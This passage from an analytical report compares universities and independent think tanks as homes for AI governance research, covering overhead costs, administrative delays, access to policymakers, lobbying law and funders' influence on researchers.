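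Congress has protected the rates so far. Its 2026 spending laws, collected in APLU's *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026), require the main science agencies to keep applying negotiated rates as they did before the dispute. A stopgap law extends that protection and also blocks the budget office's rule, according to Harvard's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). The law, which President Trump signed on 2 September according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026), expires on 11 December. The Senate's bills for 2027 would keep the negotiated rates but would not block the rule, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's 19 November analysis, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

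None of this obliges a foundation to pay more than 10% for overhead. It matters to philanthropists because a university that recovers less overhead from the government has less money to cover the shortfall from foundation grants.

### Full economic costing in Britain

British universities calculate the full economic cost of a project. They start with spending the project directly causes, such as a new researcher's salary and travel, then add the cost of permanent staff's time on the project and charges for buildings and central services. They usually set these charges per full-time researcher, so a highly paid researcher adds no more to them than a junior one.

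The public research councils normally pay 80% of a project's full cost. If a project directly causes £100,000 of spending and has £60,000 of other costs, a research council would pay £128,000, leaving the university £32,000 short. A foundation that paid the £100,000 plus 10% would leave it £50,000 short. English universities receive some public money to help with charity-funded research, but the government ties it largely to grants that British charities award through open competition. A grant that an American funder's staff chose without a competition would probably not count.

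### One project in two homes

Suppose a two-year project has $1m of direct costs, mostly salaries, and the overhead rate applies to all of them. The funder caps overhead at 10% for a university whose real rate is 55%, but pays a think tank's real rate of 29% in full.

| | University | Think tank |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Real overhead | $550,000 | $290,000 |
| Full cost | $1,550,000 | $1,290,000 |
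| Funder pays | $1,100,000 | $1,290,000 |
| Host must find elsewhere | $450,000 | $0 |

The funder saves $190,000 by choosing the university. A $10m budget would cover about $9.1m of direct costs at universities but only $7.8m at think tanks. However, the project costs more in total at the university, which contributes about 41 cents for every dollar from the funder.

The university's loss is probably smaller than $450,000. Its 55% rate is an average that includes laboratories, and a governance researcher needs little more than a desk and a library. If her project uses a third of the average facilities cost, the real rate is about 36% and the shortfall is roughly $257,000. The funder's saving is probably larger than $190,000, because MacArthur's 29% doesn't cover rent. If rent and utilities add $100,000 to the think tank's project costs, the same formula produces a grant of $1,419,000 and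 a saving of $319,000.

### Why a host rations these grants

The capped grant brings in $50,000 of overhead a year, which might pay half an administrator's salary. A federal grant with the same direct costs would bring in $275,000 a year. Someone has to advertise jobs, arrange visas and check spending for both grants. If the finance office can only handle so many grants, a dean brings in more overhead by putting the federal ones first.

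American universities often require a waiver before they accept a federal grant with less than the expected overhead, according to NEA. The applicant has to justify the lower rate, and the university checks that it can support the project without the missing money. State rules can make it harder to cover the shortfall. South Dakota doesn't let its universities pay indirect costs with state funds or tuition, and NEA describes this as more common than California's looser approach.

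Universities still take underfunded grants. They may want the prestige or a way to support junior staff in fields with few funders, or they may expect a rival to take the money if they don't. An AI governance centre can offer its host university some of these benefits, but a dean has less use for a fourth or fifth underfunded grant than for the first.

A grant can also go unspent because the host has too few staff to process it. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3m, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. According to FHI's final report, as quoted in a comment on Pablo's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), much of the money went unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze hiring altogether.

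Nobody has shown that low overhead caused that shortage. If the grant included 10% for overhead, about £1.2m would have gone to indirect costs, enough to pay several administrators for years. But overhead goes to the university first, and a faculty may receive only part of it. A funder should therefore ask which office will do the administrative work and how much of the overhead that office will receive.

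### Costs that no rate captures

After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, getting it into FHI's account within the faculty took reading and writing 308 emails. FHI's administrators jokingly called that amount of work "the Oxford", according to longtime FHI researcher Anders Sandberg in the final report. The person who sent the emails, commenting under Pablo's post as carrickflynn, confirmed that the number was not exaggerated.

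At five minutes each, 308 emails take almost 26 hours. If that time costs $50 an hour, it comes to about $1,300, which is 13% of a $10,000 grant but about 0.01% of a $10m one. Small grants to university centres are therefore poor value if they involve similar paperwork. It is hard to know how typical this paperwork was. Another former staff member, who had dealt with the faculty for four years, wrote that FHI's administrative load "was not just about the faculty".

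Slow hiring can cancel out what a funder saves by choosing a university. In the worked example, the university is about 15% cheaper, and 15% of a two-year grant is about three and a half months. If the university fills the posts that much later than the think tank would, and the unspent salaries sit in an account, the funder loses the saving. The funder can recover the money by extending the grant, but a study of a bill is worth little once the legislature has voted.

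Rules about whom a centre may hire can do more harm than delays. FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines outside the philosophy faculty. Sandberg also wrote that insistence on conventional academic backgrounds sometimes stopped FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. AI governance needs lawyers, engineers and former officials, so such rules would exclude many of its best candidates.

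Pay scales also limit hiring. Most British universities place staff on a shared national scale, and a philosophy faculty may not want to pay a young machine learning engineer more than its professors. A think tank can try to match part of an AI company's offer. Constraints like these help explain why GovAI expected lower administrative overhead outside Oxford.

A funder can pay to reduce some of these problems. Coefficient defines indirect costs as general spending that a grantee can't tie to a specific project, so an administrator who works only on the funded project would seem to count as a direct cost. Adding an $80,000 administrator raises the university project's grant to $1,188,000, still $102,000 less than the think tank's.

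An extra administrator helps only if they can approve the things that cause the delay. FHI already had its own administrators. Bostrom says one of them worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks, but the administrators still had to wait for the faculty. The extra post would probably do more good in the host's finance or personnel office than in the centre.

### What a think tank has to buy

A university also gives a centre many things that never appear in the grant budget. Its library subscribes to thousands of journals, which a think tank with 15 staff could not afford. Its doctoral students often have scholarships from elsewhere, so the centre gets research help and a chance to assess future employees at very little cost. The university already provides meeting rooms, computer support and visa sponsorship.

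Legal protection is valuable to researchers who criticise rich companies. A university has its own lawyers and insurance, and can survive a lawsuit that would bankrupt a small nonprofit. A centre can't be sure its university will use these resources on its behalf, as Puglisi's complaint about Georgetown's support shows. But a think tank has to buy all its legal help, and may need it before it has any reserves.

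Many of these costs hardly depend on an organisation's size. A think tank with five researchers needs an audit, a payroll system, insurance and a manager, much as one with 20 does. If these cost $250,000 a year and direct costs are $1m, the overhead rate is 25%. If direct costs grow to $4m and overhead doubles to $500,000, the rate falls to 12.5%. MacArthur's 29% is therefore a guide for nonprofits in general, and a new think tank may need considerably more in its first years.

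A new group can avoid some of this expense by using a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that holds a project's money and handles its administration for a fee. Hewlett expects sponsors to charge enough to cover the administrative costs of the projects they take on. The group then has to deal with a host's rules and delays again, though administering other people's projects is usually a large part of a sponsor's business.

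## Which home has better access to policymakers?

Independent think tanks have somewhat better access to policymakers than most university centres, probably because they tend to have offices in the capital, hire former officials and write for people with little time to read. A university centre can do the same if its host allows it, as CSET does, so independence itself is probably not the reason. The law also treats the two homes slightly differently, but the difference is rarely a reason for a funder to choose one over the other.

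### Five ways to reach an official

The researcher with the licensing proposal could try to reach officials in five ways, of which testimony is the most visible. A congressional committee invites her to a hearing, where she submits a written statement, speaks for about five minutes and answers questions. The majority party picks most of the witnesses and the minority usually gets at least one, so a witness is often there to support a position a legislator already holds. Committees use written work similarly. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, found that the odds of a House committee document citing a left-leaning think tank were about 50% higher when Democrats controlled the chamber.

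In a private briefing, a researcher meets an official or a legislator's aides, and nobody publishes what she says. Briefings probably matter more than hearings, because aides draft the bills and can call her again when they need help. An article posted by Rep. Min's office describes a meeting that falls between the two, a low-profile session where members of Congress heard from outside experts and industry leaders. One Republican member asked whether anyone on the panel thought the AI race might end in "our own destruction".

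Agencies also ask for written comments, through a request for information in the United States or a consultation in Britain. Anyone can reply, so a reply alone achieves little. The White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025. An official is more likely to read a comment closely if she already knows its author.

The researcher could also go on secondment, working inside an agency while her employer keeps her job open and often keeps paying her. Or she could leave for a government job, which gives her the most influence but leaves her old employer with only a friendly contact.

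### What the law allows

Private universities such as Georgetown are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, as are most American think tanks. These charities can't support or oppose candidates for office, but they can lobby as long as it isn't a "substantial part" of their activities. Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation, which excludes a lot of what people usually call lobbying.

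| What the researcher does | Is it lobbying under the tax code? |
|---|---|
| Testifies at a committee's written request | Usually not |
| Explains to a senator's aides how licensing works, without taking a side on a bill | No |
| Asks those aides to support a licensing bill | Yes |
| Publishes a full and fair analysis that ends by endorsing the bill | Usually not |
| Urges an agency to adopt a licensing rule | No |

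Because "substantial" is vague, a charity can choose a fixed limit instead. Its lobbying limit is then 20% of the first $500,000 it spends each year, plus 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1m. A think tank that spends $5m a year can spend $400,000 (8%) of that on lobbying. A university that spends $2bn a year can spend only $1m (0.05%), shared among all its departments. A large university therefore has good reason to keep the vague test, but then its lawyers may be nervous about a centre that wants to work on bills. Public universities also have to follow their state's rules.

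A think tank that wants to lobby heavily can also set up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4), which can lobby without limit, although donors can't deduct their gifts. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, has one. A university centre can't do this by itself because it has no legal identity of its own.

A private foundation must pay a penalty tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying, so in practice foundations treat such grants as banned. But a foundation can give general support to a charity that lobbies. It can also fund a project that includes some lobbying, as long as its grant doesn't exceed the project's non-lobbying budget. If the licensing project costs $500,000, of which $50,000 is for lobbying, the foundation can give up to $450,000. These rules are the same for a think tank and a private university. They give a director another reason to prefer general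 support, since she can use some of it for lobbying.

Universities have the advantage in secondments. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can borrow someone from an accredited university for up to two years and extend the arrangement for two more. Most nonprofits need a federal agency to certify them first, and not every think tank would qualify.

British charities have no numerical limit on lobbying. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, lets them campaign for a change in the law if this serves their charitable purpose. However, political campaigning can't be all they do, and they can't support a political party. Think tanks registered as educational charities must also keep their research balanced enough to count as education. Oxford and Cambridge are charities too, though a different regulator oversees them. A British think tank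 can avoid these rules by not registering as a charity, but it then goes without the tax relief.

### What officials say they want

The usual starting point is a survey of American national security officials by the political scientists Paul Avey and Michael Desch. *What do White House Policy Makers want from Researchers?* (Green, 2014) reports that 234 of the 915 officials they contacted replied. In their own summary for LSE (2014), Avey and Desch say that officials regularly follow academic research on national security but find much of it full of jargon and too concerned with technique.

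The newest survey in the same series covers more fields but had a much lower response rate. For the *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report*, Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues (2023) contacted 3,579 people who had worked on security, trade or development under George W. Bush, Obama or Trump, and 291 (8%) answered. Respondents could choose several roles for each kind of researcher.

| University scholars should contribute... | Share | Think tank researchers should contribute through... | Share |
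|---|---|---|---|
| As creators of new knowledge | 89% | Publications | 88% |
| As informal advisers | 76% | Public education | 86% |
| As formal participants | 30% | Public advocacy | 72% |
| Not at all | 1% | Lobbying Congress | 33% |

Because the two lists differ, the table can't show whether officials prefer one home to the other. It does suggest that they want research from both, and that they are much happier to get informal advice from a professor than to give her a formal role. Only a third thought that think tank researchers should lobby Congress, so a think tank that lobbies as much as the law allows may annoy some of the people it wants to persuade.

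Avey and colleagues also asked officials to name up to three main sources of information about international affairs. About 20% named academic articles or books, 36% their professional network and 48% internet news. Think-tank reports were not on the list, which limits the comparison with universities. The networks probably include people from both universities and think tanks, because 38% of the officials had at some point worked at a university and 29% at a think tank or private foundation.

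Both surveys are about foreign policy, and neither covers legislators or directly compares how much officials trust university centres and think tanks. The response rate was 8%, and officials who like researchers were probably more likely to reply. For Congress, the best substitute is to look at whom committees invite.

### Who gets invited to testify

Many people testify before Congress, so a single appearance is weaker evidence of influence than repeated invitations. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You counted 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, or about ten per hearing.

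A few think tanks testify often before House committees. According to the Investigative Reporting Workshop's *Foreign influence?*, the American Enterprise Institute testified 122 times from 2011 to 2018, the Heritage Foundation 115, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) 94 and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies 72. Together, they averaged about 50 appearances a year. All US colleges and universities combined supplied around 7% of House witnesses, although they employ far more researchers.

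Think tanks have especially good access to policymakers in foreign policy. Responsible Statecraft (2021) reported that they supplied 237 of the 622 nongovernmental witnesses (38%) at the House Foreign Affairs Committee over two sessions. But *Where Have All the Experts Gone?*, a study of national security committees from 1995 to 2020, found that the committees differed significantly in how much they used academics and think tank staff. It also found that fewer and shorter hearings had left less room for both groups.

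Access also seems to depend on how new an issue is. In a draft paper on hearings from 1969 to 2021, Dye found that academics make up a larger share of witnesses when an issue is new, and that think tanks' share grows as it matures. The proposed explanation is that universities reward people for working on problems before anyone in politics cares about them, while think tanks wait until there is an audience.

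AI hearings roughly fit this pattern. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) lists the witnesses at six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. At the first five, eight of the 17 witnesses came from technology companies, five from universities, three from the media industry and one from a state government. None represented an independent think tank. Helen Toner of CSET testified at the sixth.

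There seems to be no full count of witnesses at congressional AI hearings in 2025 and 2026, but independent think tanks were appearing regularly by then. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *AI at a Crossroads* lists four witnesses at a September 2025 hearing on state and federal AI rules. Two worked at the law schools of the University of Texas and Washington University in St. Louis, and two at think tanks, the Stimson Center and the R Street Institute. According to Legis1, a Senate committee heard in 2026 from a technology trade association, a former State Department official, the American Enterprise Institute and AI Now. Four of these eight witnesses came from independent think tanks and two from universities.

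Eight witnesses are too few to establish a trend, and other hearings had different mixes. Turner Lee (2025) testified for Brookings, a Washington think tank, before a House subcommittee in September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Your Data, Their Profit* (2026) lists a trade union's lawyer and a digital fellow at MIT who had been Visa's chief data officer as witnesses at an August 2026 hearing on AI and pricing. Witnesses like the MIT fellow are hard to sort by home, since the committee may have invited him for his experience at Visa rather than his post at MIT.

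British select committees usually publish a call for written evidence before they decide whom to hear in person. A small centre outside London can therefore at least get its argument onto the public record without an invitation.

### How CSET does it

CSET's office is within walking distance of the Capitol, not on Georgetown's main campus. Open Philanthropy's page for its first grant to CSET, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, listed goals that included producing written work and briefings "tailored to policy communities" and preparing staff and students for government jobs. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Toner said that besides publishing, the staff have always sought out the relevant policymakers, briefed them and worked with their teams on legislation.

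Her example was the controls on American investment abroad that the Biden administration was considering. CSET asked officials how they would implement the controls and whether they had the information to do it. Academics don't get much credit for working on questions like these, but officials need the answers to write the rules.

In a 2025 report, CSET used language models to help analyse nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts of the Chinese military, and found that the military was buying from newer commercial suppliers as well as its traditional state-owned ones. The Wall Street Journal got the story as an exclusive. CSET then held a conference about the report, where John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, gave the keynote speech. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) credits the work with informing congressional oversight of chip exports to China. CSET is judging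 its own influence here, but Moolenaar's decision to speak suggests that he saw some value in the report.

CSET used nearly every other channel in the same year. Its staff testified to a House subcommittee in May and a Senate committee in July, briefed congressional aides and security agencies, and answered a request for information on high-skilled immigration. They held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research for experts who strongly disagreed to look for common ground. A Space Force major presented at one of CSET's regular salons on technical talent in government. In October CSET launched an advisory board. Its members include Alan Estevez, who had run export controls as an under secretary of commerce and had given the keynote at CSET's spring symposium.

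Toner testified again on 22 April 2026, this time before the full Senate Judiciary Committee. *Stealth Stealing* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026) also lists as witnesses Mark Cohen, who holds fellowships at the Asia Society and the University of Akron, and Tom Lyons, a co-founder of the 2430 Group. According to CSET (2026), Toner explained distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another company's model, and cited recent cases of Chinese firms doing this with American firms' models. Senators needed someone who understood both distillation and China, and CSET had spent seven years hiring people with that combination of expertise.

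### The name, the office or the staff?

Georgetown's name, the Washington office and the staff's government careers could each explain CSET's access to policymakers. CSET has had all three since it started, so we can't separate their effects by looking at CSET alone, though comparisons with other organisations help a little.

The university's name is probably the least important factor. AI Now no longer carries New York University's name, and senators still invited it to testify. Axios' *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"* (2025) describes CSET first as a major Washington think tank and then as part of Georgetown. When Open Philanthropy explained why it was funding CSET, it wrote at length about the founding director, Jason Matheny, and his team, but didn't mention Georgetown's reputation. It had checked Matheny's reputation with leaders in defence, intelligence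 and policy.

A university's name may still affect how people see a witness. Leach classes Toner under academia, although her centre, CSET, works like a think tank. A senator who wants a neutral expert might well do the same, but would be less likely to mistake someone from Heritage for an academic.

Researchers can testify without having an office in Washington. The five academics at the first five Senate hearings worked in New York, Montreal, Berkeley and Boston. A Washington office helps more with briefings. An aide who suddenly has half an hour free can see someone who works nearby, and people who keep meeting at the same events come to trust each other. Video calls have reduced this advantage since 2020 but haven't removed it.

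The staff's government experience is probably the biggest reason for this access, at least to agencies. Five of the eight founding team members Open Philanthropy described had worked in the US government, in places such as the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. Former officials know which office is drafting a rule and how long a memo its head will read, and they can also go back into government. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor on the founding team, later became the White House's special adviser on AI.

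Toner is the obvious exception. Her CSET biography lists no government job, yet she has testified since 2019, when she appeared before a commission on economic and security relations with China. She had studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing, which few people in Washington had done. She was later on OpenAI's board when it tried to remove Sam Altman, and in 2024 she spoke at a Senate hearing called "Insiders' Perspectives". People with rare knowledge or a role in a famous event can evidently reach policymakers without a government career.

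If experience matters most, the host's hiring rules affect access more than its name does. Georgetown let CSET hire intelligence officers and data scientists. A centre under hiring rules like those FHI faced at Oxford would struggle to appoint a retired export-control official, whereas an independent think tank could hire one.

### Independent bodies with similar access

RAND, which Matheny now leads, is the clearest match in Washington. It runs federally funded research centres for the Pentagon and other agencies, so its staff work with officials under contract, which is hard for a grant-funded centre to copy. Toner told ChinaTalk that RAND now has a huge effort on emerging technology and national security, and that CSIS does more of the translation and data visualisation that CSET made its speciality. She takes this as proof that the model works. The model also doesn't depend on a university,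 since both RAND and CSIS are independent.

London also has independent bodies. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that advises the British government on extreme risks, has former civil servants among its leaders. The Tony Blair Institute has a former prime minister's contacts, which no university could match. The Ada Lovelace Institute often gives evidence to Parliament on AI, though it is legally part of the Nuffield Foundation, so it too has a host.

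University researchers have done at least as well in Britain when the government needed technical staff. In 2023 the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute chose Yarin Gal, an Oxford computer scientist, as a research director. Jade Leung, who had helped build GovAI while it was still at Oxford, became the institute's chief technology officer after a period at OpenAI. Oxford and Cambridge are about an hour from London by train, so a centre at either university loses less access to policymakers by staying on campus than one in California does.

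Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI partly makes up for its distance from Washington by inviting congressional aides to California each summer for a few days of classes on AI. The aides go home knowing several professors they can call. A funder could pay another university centre to do the same, or to keep a former official in Washington who can take aides' calls when a bill comes up.

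## How independent is each home of its funders?

Neither home is independent enough for a reader to ignore who paid for the research. Tenure can protect a university professor from a funder who dislikes her results, and think tanks have no equivalent. But most AI governance researchers at universities don't have tenure, and it doesn't affect whom funders choose to support. That choice is probably the most common way funders influence the field, and it is about equally effective in both homes.

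### Selecting, steering and altering

A donor who wants governments to license AI developers could influence research in three ways. He could fund researchers who already agree with him and leave them alone. He could pay for a study of how to license developers, so that the researchers don't spend their time on whether to license them. Or he could press a grantee to delete a finding that licensing would mostly help the largest companies.

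Donors can change a debate by choosing which researchers to fund, even if nobody behaves badly. Imagine 100 researchers, half for licensing and half against, who each publish two papers a year. If a donor funds 20 supporters and the grants let them publish four each, supporters now write 140 papers a year and opponents 100. An official who counts papers will find that 58% favour licensing, though no researcher has changed their mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection" when a company does it. The grants also help the chosen researchers win promotion, so the effect can continue after the funding ends.

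The best recent data cover social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) searched 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors with ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X through jobs, grants or joint papers. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a tie recent enough to disclose, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. This concentration is consistent with companies selecting which researchers to support, though they may simply prefer accomplished people, who also write more of the papers.

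Funders' steering of research is easier to see in older industries. Coca-Cola has paid for research on how inactivity causes obesity, and tobacco companies promoted work on asbestos and lung cancer. Such research can be sound and still draw attention away from the product. In the social media papers, company ties were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in work on the dynamics of the platforms. The data can't show that the companies caused this pattern, because researchers who blame users may be more willing to take company money.

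Alteration of results is the hardest kind of influence to observe, since funders and researchers both have reason to hide it. Medicine has the most evidence. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled studies of drug and device research and found that company-sponsored work was about a third more likely to reach a conclusion favourable to the product. Some of that gap may come from choices made before anyone had a result to alter, such as which statistical threshold to use. Meta's researchers accepted a lenient threshold (p < 0.1) in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. In a later collaboration on the 2020 election, leaving Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Trump by 2.6%, but the team used a stricter threshold and reported no significant effect. The adjusted p-value, 0.076, would have passed the lenient threshold. The stricter one was reasonable for a study that tested many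 outcomes, so a reader would struggle to call either choice biased.

All of this evidence concerns companies with products to defend. Most philanthropists in AI governance aren't selling anything, but they have strong opinions about which risks matter, and those opinions are enough to cause selection and steering. Some also have money in the industry. Moskovitz, for instance, was an early investor in Anthropic.

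### What tenure and boards can stop

A university can dismiss a tenured professor only for a serious reason, such as misconduct or a financial emergency. In Britain, a 1988 Act ended tenure for new appointments but protected academics' freedom to question received wisdom without risking their jobs. These rules are a good defence against pressure to alter findings. A funder who dislikes a tenured professor's paper can refuse her next grant but can't get her fired.

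University protections do much less for researchers whose jobs depend on grants. When a postdoctoral researcher's grant ends, the university can simply let her contract lapse. She has the same formal right to publish as a professor, but she risks much more by using it.

Large universities also have committees that review big donations. These committees mostly check the donor's reputation and the source of the money, and rarely look at what the recipients later write. Some universities set up proper rules only after a scandal. MIT had no policy on controversial donors in 2013, when senior administrators let its Media Lab take gifts from Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender.

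A think tank relies on its board, disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules to stay independent of its funders. A board can turn down a grant or back a director whom a donor wants removed, as long as the board doesn't depend on that donor too. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding but doesn't change it. Conflict rules usually require people to step aside from decisions that affect another employer or their own investments.

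These protections can look weak from outside, as they did at New America, a Washington think tank, in 2017. It parted with Barry Lynn and his team, who studied monopolies, two months after Lynn had praised a European fine on Google. The New York Times reported that Google and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt had given New America more than $21m over the years. New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, denied that Google had played any part and blamed Lynn's conduct towards colleagues. Outsiders couldn't tell whether she was right. A tenured professor in Lynn's position would have kept the job either way, though a university centre director paid from temporary funding might not have.

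### Technology money in computer science departments

Critics of university independence most often cite *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a 2020 study by Abdalla and Abdalla. They searched the websites and CVs of the tenured and tenure-track computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for awards or grants from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. If someone's pages had too little information, they recorded the funding as unknown.

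| Faculty | Total | Funding known | Funded by the companies | Share of known | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 267 | 149 | 77 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Those working on AI | 135 | 83 | 48 | 58% | 36–74% |
| Those with an AI ethics paper | 49 | 33 | 19 | 58% | 39–71% |

The last column shows the lowest and highest possible shares, which assume that none or all of the unknown cases had company funding. The ranges are wide, but even the lower ends are high for a field that advises governments on regulating these companies. Specialists in ethics were no more likely to have company funding than AI researchers in general, so this is not evidence that companies were targeting ethicists.

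The study's most quoted figure is that 97% of the ethics group had some financial tie to the companies. This includes doctoral fellowships, internships and past jobs at any point in a career, and excludes the 16 people whose ties were unknown. If those 16 had no ties, the figure would be 65%. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the companies meant to influence anyone, and they didn't test whether funded professors reached different conclusions. They chose four elite departments, which probably attract more company money than most.

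*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) later measured company funding paper by paper, using the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. The share acknowledging company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These shares are much lower than 52% because a professor who once won a Google award may write dozens of papers without Google's help. They are also minimums, since authors don't always acknowledge their funders. Papers with industry funding were three times as likely as those with other funding to become highly cited (12% against 4%).

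Both homes rely on disclosure as a remedy, but it often fails. In the social media study, 49% of papers had a tie that the journal's rules covered, yet readers could find one disclosed anywhere in the paper in only 20% of cases. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also compared editors' CVs with public records, which captured just 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. The study's count of ties is therefore probably too low.

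AI policy has similar lapses. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an article on AI regulation by 17 researchers, five of whom had undisclosed positions at for-profit companies. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and several company founders. By contrast, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a Stanford project that scores AI companies on openness, lists its authors' ties, including Percy Liang's as a co-founder of Together AI. It also states that the industry affiliations of its two host institutes at Stanford didn't affect the scores. Readers can't check that claim, but they at least know which of the authors' ties to ask about.

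### Do funded centres reach different conclusions?

A better test compares what centres write with who pays them. Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp tried this for energy policy, using software to score the tone of more than a million sentences. The sentences came from reports by 26 university centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *How Funding Sources Impact University Energy Center Attitudes Towards Natural Gas*. *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* reports that centres with fossil fuel money wrote more favourably about gas than about renewables, while those less dependent on such money favoured renewables.

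Jason Bordoff and Geoffrey Heal reject the result in *Comments on Almond et al* (2025). Bordoff founded Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, which takes money from energy companies. They argue that the software can't measure an author's attitude to a fuel at all. Their objection is serious because a program that counts positive words may score "gas demand grew strongly" as praise for gas. In an introduction to their papers, the centre also points out that donors give it general-use gifts and that it decides how to spend them. This answers the charge of steering but doesn't rule out selection, because a gas company can give unrestricted money to a centre whose researchers already favour gas.

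Almond is also a professor at Columbia, in the same school as the centre. He published a study that cast doubt on his colleagues' donors. The colleagues replied in public, and both sides kept their posts. A think tank analyst who did this would take a much bigger risk.

Few other studies exist even for oil and gas. Northeastern University's *University funding from fossil fuels slowing switch to green energy* reports that six researchers went through thousands of articles on industry funding from the past two decades and found only a handful about fossil fuel companies, though these did point towards influence.

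### RAND and the congressional fellows

The best-known accusation against a philanthropic funder of AI governance dates from October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow. Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing bill, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would bind companies sooner.

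Open Philanthropy had published its grant of $2,869,940 for the 2022 fellows, and the programme was then called the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship, so Lazzaro went too far in describing the influence as covert. But a voter who met one of these fellows in a senator's office would probably not have known who was paying them.

By late 2023 a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, ran the fellowship. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), its director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism. He said that Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the start, that fellows and their host offices decide what to work on, and that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes.

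Later reporting partly supports him. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Some fellows had also published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. But Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that the arrangement was a conflict of interest because fellows could work on policies in which their funders had a stake.

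Nobody has shown that a Horizon fellow took instructions from Open Philanthropy. But when a donor who thinks Congress neglects AI funds a dozen AI specialists, Congress gives AI more attention, whatever the specialists believe. Horizon's policy on donors can't prevent this kind of steering.

Politico's second major article, in December 2023, was about RAND's help with President Biden's executive order on AI. Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Jason Matheny that RAND staff had given the White House substantial drafts, especially of the section that required developers to report on powerful models. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee a few weeks earlier. RAND had described its role more modestly, as making initial recommendations for some provisions. Its spokesman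 Jeffrey Hiday, quoted in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), said that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results.

Cruz's letter is partisan and contains some errors. It calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, but Open Philanthropy's money came mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna. It also lists Matheny as a trustee of the body that helps oversee Anthropic, though he had stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. He did have a conflict of interest before then, however, because he was a trustee while RAND was advising on the order.

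The letter correctly puts Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND in 2023 at $16m. That total combines Open Philanthropy's $5.5m with the $10.5m in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, and Matheny could spend all of it as he chose. The gifts are among the field's clearest cases of selection, because a funder who trusts someone that much has no need to steer him, and the published record contains no sign that the funder altered any of RAND's findings.

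### GovAI's founder at DeepMind

GovAI has faced the more direct problem of a leader who worked for a company it studied. In 2021 Allan Dafoe took a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, so GovAI left the university and planned to keep him as co-leader. The university was stricter here than the think tank, though its reason may have been employment rules more than conflicts of interest.

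A reader of GovAI's announcement immediately objected that having a co-leader on DeepMind's payroll could affect its research. GovAI's agenda included how states might control AI companies, and regulation could cost DeepMind's owner a lot of money. GovAI answered that its policy work had seldom taken a side on whether there should be more regulation. It promised that people with a clear conflict of interest would step aside, for example if GovAI ever ranked laboratories by how responsible they were.

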